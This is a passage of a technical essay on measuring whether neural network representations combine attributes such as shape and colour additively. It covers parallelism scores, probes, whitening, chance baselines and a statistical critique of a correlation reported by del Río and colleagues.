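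We also need to subtract the attribute's average, because different sets of vectors can give the same sums. If we add (1, 1, 0) to the vectors for both shapes and subtract it from the vectors for both colours, every combination stays where it was, but the angle between "cylinder" and "green" changes. Uselis and colleagues prove that only shifts of this kind leave every combination unchanged, so the vectors become unique once we centre them for each attribute.

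Two details affect comparisons with their results. Their theorem is about differences between values, such as cylinder minus cube, while their measure uses each value minus the attribute's average. If either kind of difference is exactly orthogonal across attributes, so is the other, but intermediate scores can differ for attributes with more than two values. They also compute the cosines in the original space, without the projection and whitening used for R², so a model's cosines and R² describe different versions of its vectors.

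They also report a "within-concept" similarity, which is easy to mistake for a parallelism score. It uses the same directions but compares different values of a single attribute, such as red and blue. For an attribute with two values, it always equals 1 because the two directions are opposites by construction. With the green cylinder at (2, 3, 2), it is 1 for shape, although the parallelism score is 0.71.

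For attributes with more values, the within-concept similarity mainly measures whether the values lie along a line. Sizes from small to large might well do so, which gives a similarity near 1. If n values are all equally far from each other, the similarity is 1/(n − 1), or 0.11 for ten values. Neither result shows whether a shift is the same in different contexts, because the averaging has already removed the differences between contexts.

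### Cross-condition generalisation

The scores so far describe the positions of the vectors. Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a linear probe for one attribute still works when another attribute changes. For shape, we train the probe on the red objects and test it on the green ones, then swap the colours and average the two accuracies.

Given one point for each shape, a standard linear probe puts its boundary halfway between the two points, at right angles to the line that joins them. This makes it possible to work out when an exact sum passes the test. Let s be the shape shift, c the colour shift and θ the angle between them. Each red object is at a distance of |s|/2 from the boundary. Changing the colour moves both objects by |c| cos θ along the shape direction, and the probe still gets both right if this movement is too small to reach the boundary:

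|cos θ| < |s| / (2|c|)

In the parallelogram, |s| is 2 and |c| is 3.61, so the limit for shape is 0.28. The actual cosine is 0.55, which is above that limit, and the shape probe trained on red objects labels both green objects as cylinders. For colour, the two lengths are swapped and the limit is 0.90, so the colour probe makes no mistakes. The same cross-attribute cosine causes errors for the attribute with the shorter shift but not for the other, so no single threshold for "orthogonal enough" can work for every attribute.

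The table gives all the measures for four arrangements. The red cube is always at (0, 0, 0) and the red cylinder at (2, 0, 0). "Shape probe" and "colour probe" are cross-condition accuracies, and a point exactly on the boundary counts as half right.

| Green cube, green cylinder | Shape parallelism | Colour parallelism | Cross-attribute cosine | Additive fit | Shape probe | Colour probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
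| (0, 3, 0), (2, 3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 3, 0), (2, 3, 2) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 87.5% | 100% |
| (0, 3, 0), (4, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 87.5% | 75% |
| (2, 3, 0), (4, 3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The arrangement with the worst probe result in the table has perfect parallelism and a perfect additive fit. The second and third rows have the same colour parallelism and almost the same additive fit, but the colour probe makes mistakes in only one of them.

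Bernardi and colleagues note that cross-condition generalisation typically improves when the probe is trained on more conditions, so two scores are comparable only if the probes were trained on similar shares of the conditions. They usually trained on three of the four conditions in each group, tested on the remaining one in each, and averaged over all such choices.

When there are few conditions, averaging over all choices of training conditions can lower the score even if the geometry is perfect. With four points and one training condition from each group, the choices include training on the red cube and the green cylinder. Colour and shape are then perfectly confounded, as in the most extreme data of del Río and colleagues, so nothing in the training data determines which of the two a probe should learn. On the perfect rectangle, a shape probe trained on these two points gets both of the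 others wrong, because the colour shift is longer than the shape shift and mostly determines the boundary. The opposite diagonal fails in the same way, so the average for shape is only 50%.

A good probe result doesn't imply that representations are exact sums of attribute vectors, either. A probe classifies a point correctly anywhere on the right side of its boundary, so the points can move considerably without changing its accuracy. Uselis and colleagues construct examples in which linear probes classify every combination correctly while the additive fit has an R² as low as 0.32. They trained those probes on all the combinations, so this is ordinary decoding, a weaker test than cross-condition generalisation, but points can also move without changing accuracy in the stronger test.

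### Disentanglement and completeness

Some studies also report disentanglement and completeness, two scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018) introduced in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Both concern the individual numbers in a hidden vector, called its dimensions. Disentanglement is high if each dimension helps to predict only one attribute. Completeness is high if a single dimension is enough to predict each attribute. The two scores can differ. If ten dimensions all carry shape and nothing else, for example, disentanglement is perfect but completeness is poor.

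Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas. Train a probe to predict each of K attributes from the L dimensions, and let Rᵢⱼ be the relative importance of dimension i for predicting attribute j, scaled so that the importances for each attribute add up to 1. Then divide each dimension's importances by their total to get Pᵢⱼ, the share of that dimension's importance that goes to attribute j. The scores are 1 minus an entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread:

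disentanglement of dimension i = 1 + Σ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, summed over attributes j

completeness of attribute j = 1 + Σ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ, summed over dimensions i

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. Overall completeness is a plain average over attributes, while overall disentanglement gives more weight to dimensions with more total importance, so unused dimensions don't count.

In the rectangle, the first dimension carries shape, the second carries colour and the third carries neither, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. Rotating the whole rectangle by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two dimensions makes each of them equally important for shape and colour. Disentanglement then drops to 0 and completeness to 0.37. Rotation doesn't change any angle or distance, so every other measure in the table stays the same, and the next layer could rotate the vectors back. Eastwood and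 colleagues also point out that if a code mixes the attributes evenly but linearly, a linear probe can recover them perfectly even though disentanglement is 0.

The disentanglement and completeness scores can also be too high. With the green cylinder at (2, 3, 2), a sparse linear probe, which uses as few dimensions as possible, needs only the first dimension for shape and only the second for colour. Both scores are 1, even though the parallelism score for shape is 0.71. The probe ignores the third dimension, so neither score reflects differences along it.

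Under stricter conditions, perfect scores do imply the ideal geometry. Eastwood and colleagues prove that each dimension is then a function of a single attribute, provided that there are exactly as many dimensions as attributes, the probe predicts perfectly, and a dimension has zero importance only when the probe doesn't depend on it. The hidden vectors are then exact sums with orthogonal directions. Transformers have far more dimensions than the few attributes in such tests, so this guarantee rarely applies to them.

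Dependence on the axes is reasonable when each dimension is supposed to be interpretable on its own. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses the two scores to evaluate interpretability methods, where one feature per concept is a natural goal. This dependence is a drawback for predicting held-out accuracy, because a network can generalise well with attributes spread over many dimensions.

### Choosing a measure

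The parallelism score for the cube-to-cylinder contrast is the right test of whether that change has the same effect for every colour, provided objects are matched by colour and no maximum is taken over matchings. It should be reported with the score for colour, which detects cube-to-cylinder shifts that keep their direction but vary in length between colours. The additive fit is better for measuring how much of the whole geometry comes from separate attributes, especially when many combinations are missing and few contrasts have a matching partner.

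The cross-attribute cosine measures whether changing the colour interferes with reading the shape, but it must be interpreted together with the lengths of the two shifts. Cross-condition generalisation directly tests whether a linear rule learned in some contexts works in others. It combines the effects of lengths, angles and noise, so it does not show which of them caused a failure, and its result also depends on the choice of probe and training contexts. Disentanglement and completeness are useful mainly for checking whether individual dimensions correspond to individual attributes.

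A good single number to report alongside a parallelism score is |c| |cos θ| / |s|, the distance that a change of colour moves an object along the shape direction, as a fraction of the shape shift. For exact sums, a shape probe trained on one colour starts to fail on the other when this fraction reaches one half. The fraction is 0 in the rectangle and 1 in the parallelogram, although both have the same parallelism score.

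## Telling structure from chance, noise and dominant dimensions

A raw parallelism score is hard to interpret. A score of 0.3 could come from perfectly parallel shifts with added noise, or from shifts that are only loosely parallel. It could also come from one oversized coordinate, or from a choice of pairs that would give 0.3 even for random points.

### What chance produces

In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. Averaging over many pairs narrows the spread, so the mean cosine across the 120 pairs formed by 16 random contrast vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.006. By that standard, a mean cosine of 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence of structure.

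Real hidden vectors rarely use all their dimensions equally. If nearly all the variation lies in ten directions, the spread of a single cosine is about 1/√10, or 0.32, so a cosine of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. The cross-attribute cosine averages absolute values, so its chance level is about 0.8/√n for n equally used dimensions, which is 0.05 for 256 dimensions and 0.25 for ten. A cross-attribute cosine of 0.05 is therefore no evidence that training has separated the attributes.

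The cosine expected by chance isn't always 0. If a, b and c are independent random points, each at an average squared distance σ² from the centre, the arrows from c to a and from c to b have an expected dot product of σ², because both contain −c. Each arrow has an expected squared length of 2σ², so the cosine between them is about 0.5.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in a control experiment in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. The vectors from a general concept, such as mammal, to two of its members, such as dog and cat, had an average cosine of −0.30. When they replaced the general concept with a random unrelated one, the cosine rose to 0.73. The shared starting point accounts for 0.5 of this, and the resemblance between the two members probably accounts for the rest.

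The parallelism score avoids this problem because it compares the shift from red cube to red cylinder with the shift from green cube to green cylinder, which have no object in common. Comparing a shape shift with a colour shift can cause the problem, since the shifts from red cube to red cylinder and from red cube to green cube both start at the red cube. Averaging over a complete grid of combinations cancels the effect, but it returns if one combination is missing. If the green cylinder is missing and the other three points are random, the direction from the average cube to the average cylinder has an expected cosine of −0.5 with the direction from the average red object to the average green one.

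The additive fit has a chance level too, because a sum of attribute vectors can partly match pure noise. With M combinations and attributes that have n₁, n₂, … values, the expected R² for random vectors is

(Σ (nᵢ − 1)) / (M − 1)

This is 0.67 for two shapes and two colours, 0.22 for eight of each, and practically 0 for a dataset with thousands of combinations.

### Shuffling the labels

These formulas assume that the points are random in a simple way. Shuffling the labels instead gives a chance level for the actual vectors, however unevenly they are spread. Ito and colleagues shuffled the labels within each of their three kinds of rule 1,000 times and recomputed the parallelism score each time. A real score counts as significant if very few of the shuffled scores reach it. Because they tested every region of the cortex, they also applied a correction that limits the chance of any false positive.

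The regions that passed averaged only 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. A score far below 1 can therefore be well above chance, especially in brain scans like these, where each of the 64 tasks appeared in only two short blocks.

With two shapes, the test needs at least six colours to get below the usual 5% threshold. Swapping the shape labels within one colour reverses that colour's contrast vector, but reversing every vector at once leaves the score unchanged, so N colours give only 2^(N−1) different shuffled scores. Two colours give just two scores, so even a perfect result would occur by chance half the time. The smallest design that allows a blind score, with two shapes and three colours, is also far too small.

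A significant result means that cubes and cylinders differ consistently across colours. It doesn't show that each object is paired correctly, which was the problem with the arrow from France to Beijing. This limitation matters less here, because a shape probe only needs cubes and cylinders to lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network's representations can also have structure that follows the labels. Two pictures that differ only in the object's position have related pixels, and a network with random weights preserves some of that relation.

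Uselis and colleagues measured this by running their analysis on a CLIP-type image encoder with random weights. Its additive fit ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 across their three main datasets, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for trained encoders. Those datasets have so many combinations that the formula above gives a chance level below 0.004, so the untrained encoder's score must come mostly from structure in the pictures. Restricting the fit to directions that the probes use may also raise it. An additive fit of 0.4 could therefore come from a trained or an untrained network, depending on the dataset.

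The untrained encoder's cross-attribute cosine averaged 0.32, about three times that of the trained encoders, and was about 0.5 in a variant that used the text encoder's vectors as probes. Random directions in a space of that size would score about 0.03, so the untrained encoder's vectors are probably concentrated in a few directions. The trained encoders are much closer to orthogonal than the untrained one, but less orthogonal than random directions.

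One random network is a weak baseline for a set of encoders that differ in size and design. A better baseline would be several untrained copies of each model, each with a different random initialisation, because part of the difference between two models' scores may come from their architecture.

The form of the input can also produce a perfect score. In the networks of Ito and colleagues, each rule had its own on/off input unit. Changing one logical rule to another therefore changed the input by the same vector in every context, so the input had a parallelism score of 1 before any processing. When computing the score, Ito and colleagues added noise to the inputs to make the input vectors less orthogonal, which they note kept the networks' scores low. The scores are still useful for comparing networks that received the same noise, but their absolute size means little.

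Shang and colleagues found high cosines that had nothing to do with learning. For each input, they subtracted one model's vector from another's, then compared these differences between inputs. The average cosines were 0.87 to 0.96, even for untrained networks, because every difference contained the same gap between the two models' average vectors. Subtracting one input's vector from another's within each model cancels the averages. When they compared these differences between the two models, the cosines were close to 0 for untrained networks and well above 0 for trained ones.

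### How noise lowers the score

Noise has the opposite effect, and can make perfect geometry look like chance. Suppose that changing a cube to a cylinder causes exactly the same shift s for red and green objects, but each measured contrast vector also contains noise:

v₁ = s + e₁ and v₂ = s + e₂

Let S be the squared length of s, and N the average squared length of the noise in a contrast vector. If the noise terms are independent of each other and average to zero, the terms that involve them drop out of the expected dot product, which leaves S. The noise does add to the lengths, so each contrast vector has an expected squared length of S + N. The expected cosine is therefore roughly

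S / (S + N)

The approximation is good when the noise spreads over many dimensions, because the lengths then vary little.

For single inputs, N is the 2σ² in the previous section's formula for individual objects, and averaging n inputs per hidden vector reduces it to 2σ²/n. For example, if a network has perfectly parallel geometry, a shift of length 2 (so S is 4) and a variance of 40 per input, then N for single inputs is 80 and the expected cosine is 4/84, or 0.05. In the same network, averaging 20 inputs reduces N to 4 and raises the expected cosine to 0.5, and averaging 200 reduces N to 0.4 and raises it to 0.91.

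Two papers' scores are comparable only if they average over similar numbers of inputs with similar amounts of variation. Noise may also explain a difference between two models in the same study. Suppose one model's hidden vectors vary less with lighting and position than another's. The first model will have the higher parallelism score and will probably classify held-out objects better, even if the true shifts are equally parallel in both. Across many such models, noise alone would make score and accuracy correlate.

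One can correct for this by splitting the inputs for each combination into two halves and computing the contrast vectors separately for each half. The cosine between the two halves' contrasts for the same colour estimates S/(S + N), since both halves have the same true shift. The cosine between contrasts for two different colours, each computed from half the inputs, is roughly that value multiplied by the true cosine. If the first cosine is 0.5 and the second is 0.3, the true cosine is about 0.6. The correction becomes unreliable when the first cosine is close to 0. The corrected score also describes averages, whereas the model has to classify one picture at a time, so both the corrected and uncorrected scores are worth reporting.

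### From concepts to individual samples

Shang and colleagues compared 44 vision and language models and found a large gap between results for averages and for single samples. They reduced each model's vectors to the same number of dimensions, whitened them and rotated one model's space to match the other's. Then they measured whether the direction from one input to another was the same in both models. This tests parallelism between models rather than between contexts within one model, but noise affects both measurements in the same way.

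For single images and captions, the average cosine was 0.45 between vision models and 0.73 between language models. For concepts, each represented by the average of its members, it was 0.73 and 0.91. Averaging away details such as background, pose and wording probably explains much of the increase, but the single-sample and concept comparisons also used different datasets. Keeping only the 20 directions with the most variance, instead of 500, raised the vision models' average for single images from 0.45 to 0.69.

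They also ran two simulations to test whether samples inherit their geometry from concepts. They placed a hierarchy of 84 concepts in two artificial 512-dimensional spaces and built each sample as a weighted combination of concepts. In the first, they independently varied how parallel the arrows between concepts were across the two spaces and how consistent the offset between the spaces was. Parallelism between samples followed parallelism between concepts, not the offset. In the second, they varied the angle between a general concept and the shifts that lead to its more specific members. Parallelism between samples was highest at 90 degrees and fell as the angle moved away from that.

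The first result is almost unavoidable given how the simulation works. If samples are weighted sums of concepts, the arrows between samples are weighted sums too, so disagreement among the concept-level arrows carries over to them. The simulations show that bad concept-level geometry is enough to lower the scores of individual samples. Noise can also lower them, even when the concepts are perfectly arranged. A low score for single inputs could therefore come from either, but one that persists after heavy averaging suggests bad geometry.

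### A few dominant coordinates

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|), so a few very large coordinates can determine it. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this in the early transformer language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the final layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. In the two layers before it, a single coordinate produced at least 99% of the average cosine between random words.

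Subtraction removes part of this problem. A large coordinate that is always 180 makes all raw hidden vectors look alike, but it cancels exactly in every contrast vector. Any variation in that coordinate between inputs remains. Suppose that, outside the dominant coordinate, the shape shifts for red and green objects each have length 2 and are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the dominant coordinate rises by 7 in both contrasts, the cosine becomes 49/53, or 0.92. If the shape shifts are instead parallel, but the dominant coordinate rises by 7 in one contrast and falls by 7 in the other, the cosine is −45/53, or −0.85.

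The large coordinates vary. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from the final layer of XLNet and recomputed the cosines between words. The new cosines explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones. When they deleted three coordinates from GPT-2's final layer, the new cosines explained 23%. These figures are for raw vectors, so they don't measure how much of the problem remains in contrast vectors, but they make it likely that some does.

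The dominant coordinates also correlated strongly with a word's position and with punctuation, which could easily inflate a parallelism score. For example, if "cylinder" takes up more tokens than "cube", replacing "cube" with "cylinder" pushes every later token to a later position, and a coordinate that tracks position will shift in the same way for every colour.

High variance doesn't imply importance. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, the coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones whose removal changed the models' predictions most. Newer models may behave differently, but it takes little compute to calculate each coordinate's term in the cosine sum and see whether a handful of them produce the whole score.

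### What whitening fixes and what it breaks

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity. Only the division affects contrast vectors. Whitening goes further and rescales along the directions in which the vectors vary, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.

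Uselis and colleagues illustrate the benefit of whitening with constructed examples that have two attributes and two dimensions. In one, the first attribute causes a large shift and noise obscures the rest. Whitening lowers the additive fit from 0.81 to 0.51. In another, the vectors contain no information about the second attribute, but the fit is 0.99 because the first attribute accounts for nearly all the variance. Whitening lowers it to 0.56. When the vectors are exact sums, the fit is 1 before and after whitening.

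Even 0.56 is high for a representation that lacks one of its two attributes. After whitening, R² is the average of the R² values in each direction, here about 1 for the first and 0.13 for the second. Shang and colleagues reproduce these examples and describe an eight-by-eight grid, for which pure noise would score 0.22 on average. Whitening stops the strong attribute from hiding the weak one, but the score still has to be compared with the one expected by chance.

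Whitening can also hide good structure, because it enlarges every low-variance direction, including those that contain only noise. Suppose shape shifts the hidden vector by 2 in one direction, and 20 other directions each contain noise with a variance of 0.001. For single inputs, N is 0.04 and the parallelism score is about 0.99. Whitening raises the variance of every noise direction to 1, so N becomes 40 and the score falls to 4/44, or 0.09. Uselis and colleagues reduce this risk by first discarding the directions that their probes don't use.

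A more serious objection is that whitening a balanced set of points can guarantee that a test for orthogonality on those same points succeeds. Take the slanted parallelogram from the previous section, with a shape shift s = (2, 0) and a colour shift c = (2, 3). The covariance of its four points is (ssᵀ + ccᵀ)/4. Whitening turns this matrix into the identity, which in two dimensions requires the new shifts to have length 2 and be at right angles. The cross-attribute cosine drops from 0.55 to 0, as it would for any parallelogram that isn't completely flat. This is a good reason to compute cross-attribute cosines in the original space, as Uselis and colleagues do.

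### Choosing an inner product that fits the outputs

Whitening changes the inner product, which is the rule for computing lengths and angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe which properties depend on the inner product. If a change of attribute always causes the same shift, it still does after any invertible linear transformation. Only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling preserve angles. Perfectly parallel directions therefore stay parallel in any coordinates, but a parallelism score of 0.3 or a claim of orthogonality depends on the coordinates used.

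Training on outputs alone doesn't determine which coordinates are right. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden vector and a fixed output vector for that token. If we double the first number in every hidden vector and halve it in every output vector, the dot products and the model's predictions stay the same. But the hidden directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were orthogonal, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that predictions stay the same when we apply any invertible transformation to the output vectors and its inverse transpose to the hidden vectors.

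Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product to fit the outputs. Their "causal inner product" makes two concepts orthogonal if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). It is usually estimated by whitening the output vectors with their own covariance, as in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

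Hidden vectors need the opposite transformation. If Σ is the covariance of the output vectors, then the cosine between two hidden contrast vectors u and v becomes

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Adding u to the final hidden vector raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, and so does adding v. The formula gives the correlation between these two sets of changes across the whole vocabulary. Two shifts are parallel in this sense if they have the same effect on the scores, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. A large coordinate that barely affects the outputs therefore barely affects the cosine.

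Shang and colleagues instead whiten hidden vectors by their own covariance, and present this as an approximation to the causal inner product. The two can differ a great deal, because the causal inner product weights directions by their effect on the outputs, while whitening weights them by the inverse of their variance. The causal inner product applies directly only to the last layer, because earlier hidden vectors go through more processing before they reach the outputs.

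Orthogonality between concept directions may not reflect real structure. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions anyway and that whitening can create it. A sensible control is to compute the cosines between directions for random or unrelated concepts, using the same inner product.

Some parts of a transformer have no meaningful angles. Attention takes dot products between two kinds of vectors, called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that stretching one kind and shrinking the other leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a parallelism score computed on either kind alone depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The hidden vectors that pass from layer to layer don't change under this particular transformation.

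Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one specific set of weights and that its angles are facts about that network. But they say researchers must show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

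## The correlation in transformers trained from scratch

A parallelism score is useful as a predictor only if networks with higher scores do better on held-out combinations. The most direct evidence for this in transformers comes from del Río and colleagues, who trained small networks on many versions of one dataset and compared each network's score with its accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.73, but nearly all of it could come from one property of the training data, the number of colours.

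### The task and the basic failure

The task is to fill in missing words in a scene's description. The training scenes leave out cubes and cylinders in certain colours. The accuracies below are for cubes and cylinders only.

The network is a transformer encoder, so each token can draw on all the tokens before and after it. Del Río and colleagues used four layers and hidden vectors of 256 numbers, and cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained on 75,000 samples for 1,000 passes through the data, tested on 15,000, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

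With eight colours, the network got the shape right 99.6% of the time on familiar combinations and 0.6% of the time on held-out ones. Its accuracy on colour fell from 94.1% to 50.5%. Networks trained on an eighth of the data got the shape right slightly more often on held-out combinations, at 2.1%.

### Three changes to the training data

Del Río and colleagues then tried to weaken the link between colour and shape in three ways. The first was to add colours. They divided each of the red, green and blue channels into two to six levels, which gives 8, 27, 64, 125 or 216 colours. They expected more colours to make it harder for a network to memorise which colours go with which shapes. If images have 6.5 objects on average, the training set contains about 490,000 objects, or about 61,000 per colour with eight colours and 2,300 per colour with 216.

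The second change, which they call burstiness, limits an image to three colours. They applied it to none, half or all of the training images. The third, latent intervention, randomly shifts the hue of everything in an image, and they set the strength of the shift to one of three levels. The shift changes a cube's colour but not its shape.

The table gives the results by number of colours. The range in the fourth column covers six settings: no further change, two levels of burstiness and three strengths of hue shift.

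| Colours | Familiar shape accuracy | Held-out shape accuracy | Held-out shape, range over six settings | Held-out colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 0.3–0.9% | 50.5% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 1.1–4.7% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% | 48.5–63.8% | 73.0% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% | 79.2–85.8% | 67.0% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 90.0–92.4% | 77.9% |

Adding colours had by far the largest effect, raising held-out shape accuracy from 0.6% to 90.0%. Even with a quarter of the training data, the 216-colour network reached 81.0%. Going from 8 to 27 colours hardly changed shape accuracy, but it raised held-out accuracy for material and size from about 90% to about 97%.

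The other two changes helped mostly at 64 colours, where limiting every image to three colours raised held-out shape accuracy from 48.5% to 63.3% and the strongest hue shifts raised it to 63.8%. Neither had an effect at 8 colours, and at 216 there was little room for improvement. Limiting the colours in each image also made the networks worse at naming colours. Del Río and colleagues report a loss of up to 14.3 percentage points, at 64 colours, but their table shows a larger one at 216 colours, from 77.9% to 57.3%.

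### The capacity test

One possible explanation for the effect of extra colours is that the network can't store every combination of colour and shape, so it has to learn the two separately. If so, a smaller network should generalise better even with eight colours.

Del Río and colleagues reduced the hidden vectors from 256 numbers to 128, 64 and 32, and held-out shape accuracy stayed between 0.0% and 0.2%. Held-out colour accuracy fell from 50.5% to 4.6% for the smallest network. Enlarging the 216-colour network's vectors raised held-out shape accuracy from 90.0% to 93.5% with 512 numbers and to 92.4% with 1,024, whereas accuracy should have fallen if the vectors' limited size had been forcing the network to generalise.

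This rules out the simple version of the explanation. The larger networks are better evidence for this than the small ones, whose test is a bit weak because eight colours are very few to memorise. Even the smallest network had enough capacity to recognise the shapes of 90.8% of familiar objects, so it probably had enough left to remember which shape goes with each of eight colours.

### The score and its correlation with accuracy

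Del Río and colleagues computed each parallelism score from their 3,500 matched sets of objects and averaged it over five runs. The networks they plot have scores between about 0.30 and 0.55. They report no scores for shuffled labels or untrained networks, so it's hard to say how far above chance 0.30 is. The sampled objects may also include held-out combinations.

Across all their networks, the score's correlation with held-out shape accuracy was 0.73. They write that they also related the score to colour accuracy, but give no correlation for it.

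Del Río and colleagues don't state how many networks the correlation covers, but one can work it out from the p-value. For n independent points, a correlation r corresponds to

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and t and n together determine p. With r at 0.73 and n at 50, t is 7.4 and p is close to the published value. The number of points then gives a 95% confidence interval, using the standard method of adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3) on the scale of the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r. In the next table, the correlations and p-values are the published ones, and the last two columns are calculations from them.

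| Networks | Correlation | p-value | Approximate n | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.000000002 | 50 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| More colours | 0.76 | 0.0007 | 16 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Fewer colours per image | 0.69 | 0.0055 | 14 or 15 | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| Hue shifts | 0.73 | 0.00003 | 25 | 0.47 to 0.87 |

So each of the three correlations is compatible with anything from a weak to a very strong relationship, and their similarity means little. The group sizes add up to more than 50, presumably because the groups share some unaltered networks.

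Even these intervals assume that the points are independent, which they may not be. The three changes make 30 distinct settings, each trained with three seeds, for 90 networks in total. The plot has about 50 points, which matches neither number. If some points are repeat runs of the same setting, the true intervals are wider.

### Five clusters instead of fifty points

A bigger problem is visible in the table of accuracies. Held-out shape accuracy is below 5% for every setting with 8 or 27 colours and above 79% for every setting with 125 or 216. The settings with 64 colours lie in between. Across all 30 settings, the number of colours accounts for 99.5% of the variance in held-out shape accuracy. (This and the other figures in this part are calculations from the published tables.)

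A correlation computed over clusters like these can be high even if the score predicts nothing within any of them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through the same problem for companies that use a test score to predict how changes to a language-model product will perform. It starts from the fact that the covariance of pooled data is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of the groups' averages. Take two equally common groups in which the score and the outcome are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1. If one group's averages are d above the overall average on both measures, and the other's are d below, the pooled correlation is

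d² / (1 + d²)

This reaches 0.73 when d is 1.64. Two groups about 3.3 standard deviations apart can therefore produce the correlation that del Río and colleagues found, even with no relationship within either group.

We can also put a limit on how much the relationship within clusters could have contributed. A pooled correlation splits into two parts:

r = √(BₓBᵧ) × r_between + √(WₓWᵧ) × r_within

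Here Bₓ and Bᵧ are the shares of variance in the score and the accuracy that lie between clusters, and Wₓ and Wᵧ are the shares within them. Since Wᵧ is 0.005 over the 30 settings, the second part can't exceed √0.005, or about 0.07. The pooled figure would therefore be much the same whether the score ranked the networks within each cluster perfectly, at random or in exactly the wrong order.

Including the six settings with smaller training sets raises this limit to 0.20. It could be higher still if the roughly 50 points include networks trained on other datasets, which have no published accuracy tables.

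Splitting the correlation by type of change, as del Río and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. They tested three levels of burstiness at each of the five numbers of colours, which makes 15 settings. That matches the 14 or 15 points recovered from the p-value, so the burstiness group probably contains all five clusters too. The hue-shift group probably does as well.

If the number of colours explains the whole correlation, the 50 points count as roughly five independent ones. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.73 has a p-value of about 0.16, and significance at the 5% level requires a correlation of 0.88. The correlation between the five cluster averages may well be higher than 0.73, because averaging removes some of the noise in the score, but it would still be between two quantities that both change as colours are added.

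Such a correlation can be misleading. In the tables, accuracy on familiar shapes has a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy on held-out shapes over all 30 settings, but about +0.3 among settings with the same number of colours. The overall correlation is negative because eight-colour networks do very well on familiar combinations and very badly on new ones. It therefore doesn't show that networks generalise better if they learn the training combinations less well.

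### Predictors that need no look inside the network

Familiar accuracy is also a useful baseline for the parallelism score. Measuring it requires no hidden vectors or held-out data, and its correlation with held-out accuracy is almost as large as the score's, though in the opposite direction. The logarithm of the number of colours is an even simpler predictor, and its correlation with held-out shape accuracy is 0.94 across the 30 settings.

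The difference is larger when measured by prediction error. Held-out shape accuracy has a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across these settings, so a predictor with a correlation of 0.73 would typically be off by about 27 points. Using the average accuracy for the relevant number of colours as the prediction would give an error of about 3 points.

Del Río and colleagues also examined a predictor that uses only the training data, the normalised mutual information (NMI) between colour and shape. Its correlation with held-out shape accuracy was −0.79, compared with 0.73 for the parallelism score. The difference in strength is too small to rank the two predictors, especially as the figures may cover different sets of networks. But NMI can be calculated before training starts, while the parallelism score requires a trained network and thousands of labelled objects.

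NMI depends partly on the number of colours. Suppose that each shape makes up a third of the objects, and that each colour appears on either cubes or cylinders but not both, while spheres come in every colour. An object's colour then rules out one shape and leaves a one-third chance of a sphere and a two-thirds chance of the remaining shape. This lowers the uncertainty about shape from 1.58 bits to 0.92, so the mutual information is 0.67 bits, however many colours there are. A common way to normalise it is to divide by the average of the two attributes' entropies. The entropy of colour is 3 bits for eight equally common colours and 7.75 bits for 216. NMI is therefore 0.29 (0.67/2.29) with eight colours but 0.14 (0.67/4.67) with 216, although colour predicts shape equally well in both cases.

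Del Río and colleagues also found that networks trained on more colours generalised better even when the datasets had similar NMI. They conclude that diversity helps in some way other than by reducing NMI. The calculation strengthens their case, because at equal NMI the networks with more colours did better despite a stronger misleading clue. With this way of normalising, an NMI of 0.14 means that the clue is as informative as it can be with 216 colours, but only about half as informative as it could be with eight.

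Other studies also find that properties of the training data predict generalisation. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance on new combinations of objects rises steadily with how often the individual objects occurred in its training data. The relationship is multiplicative, so one rare object is enough to lower performance on a combination. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), Wold and colleagues linked generalisation to the entropy of the training data.

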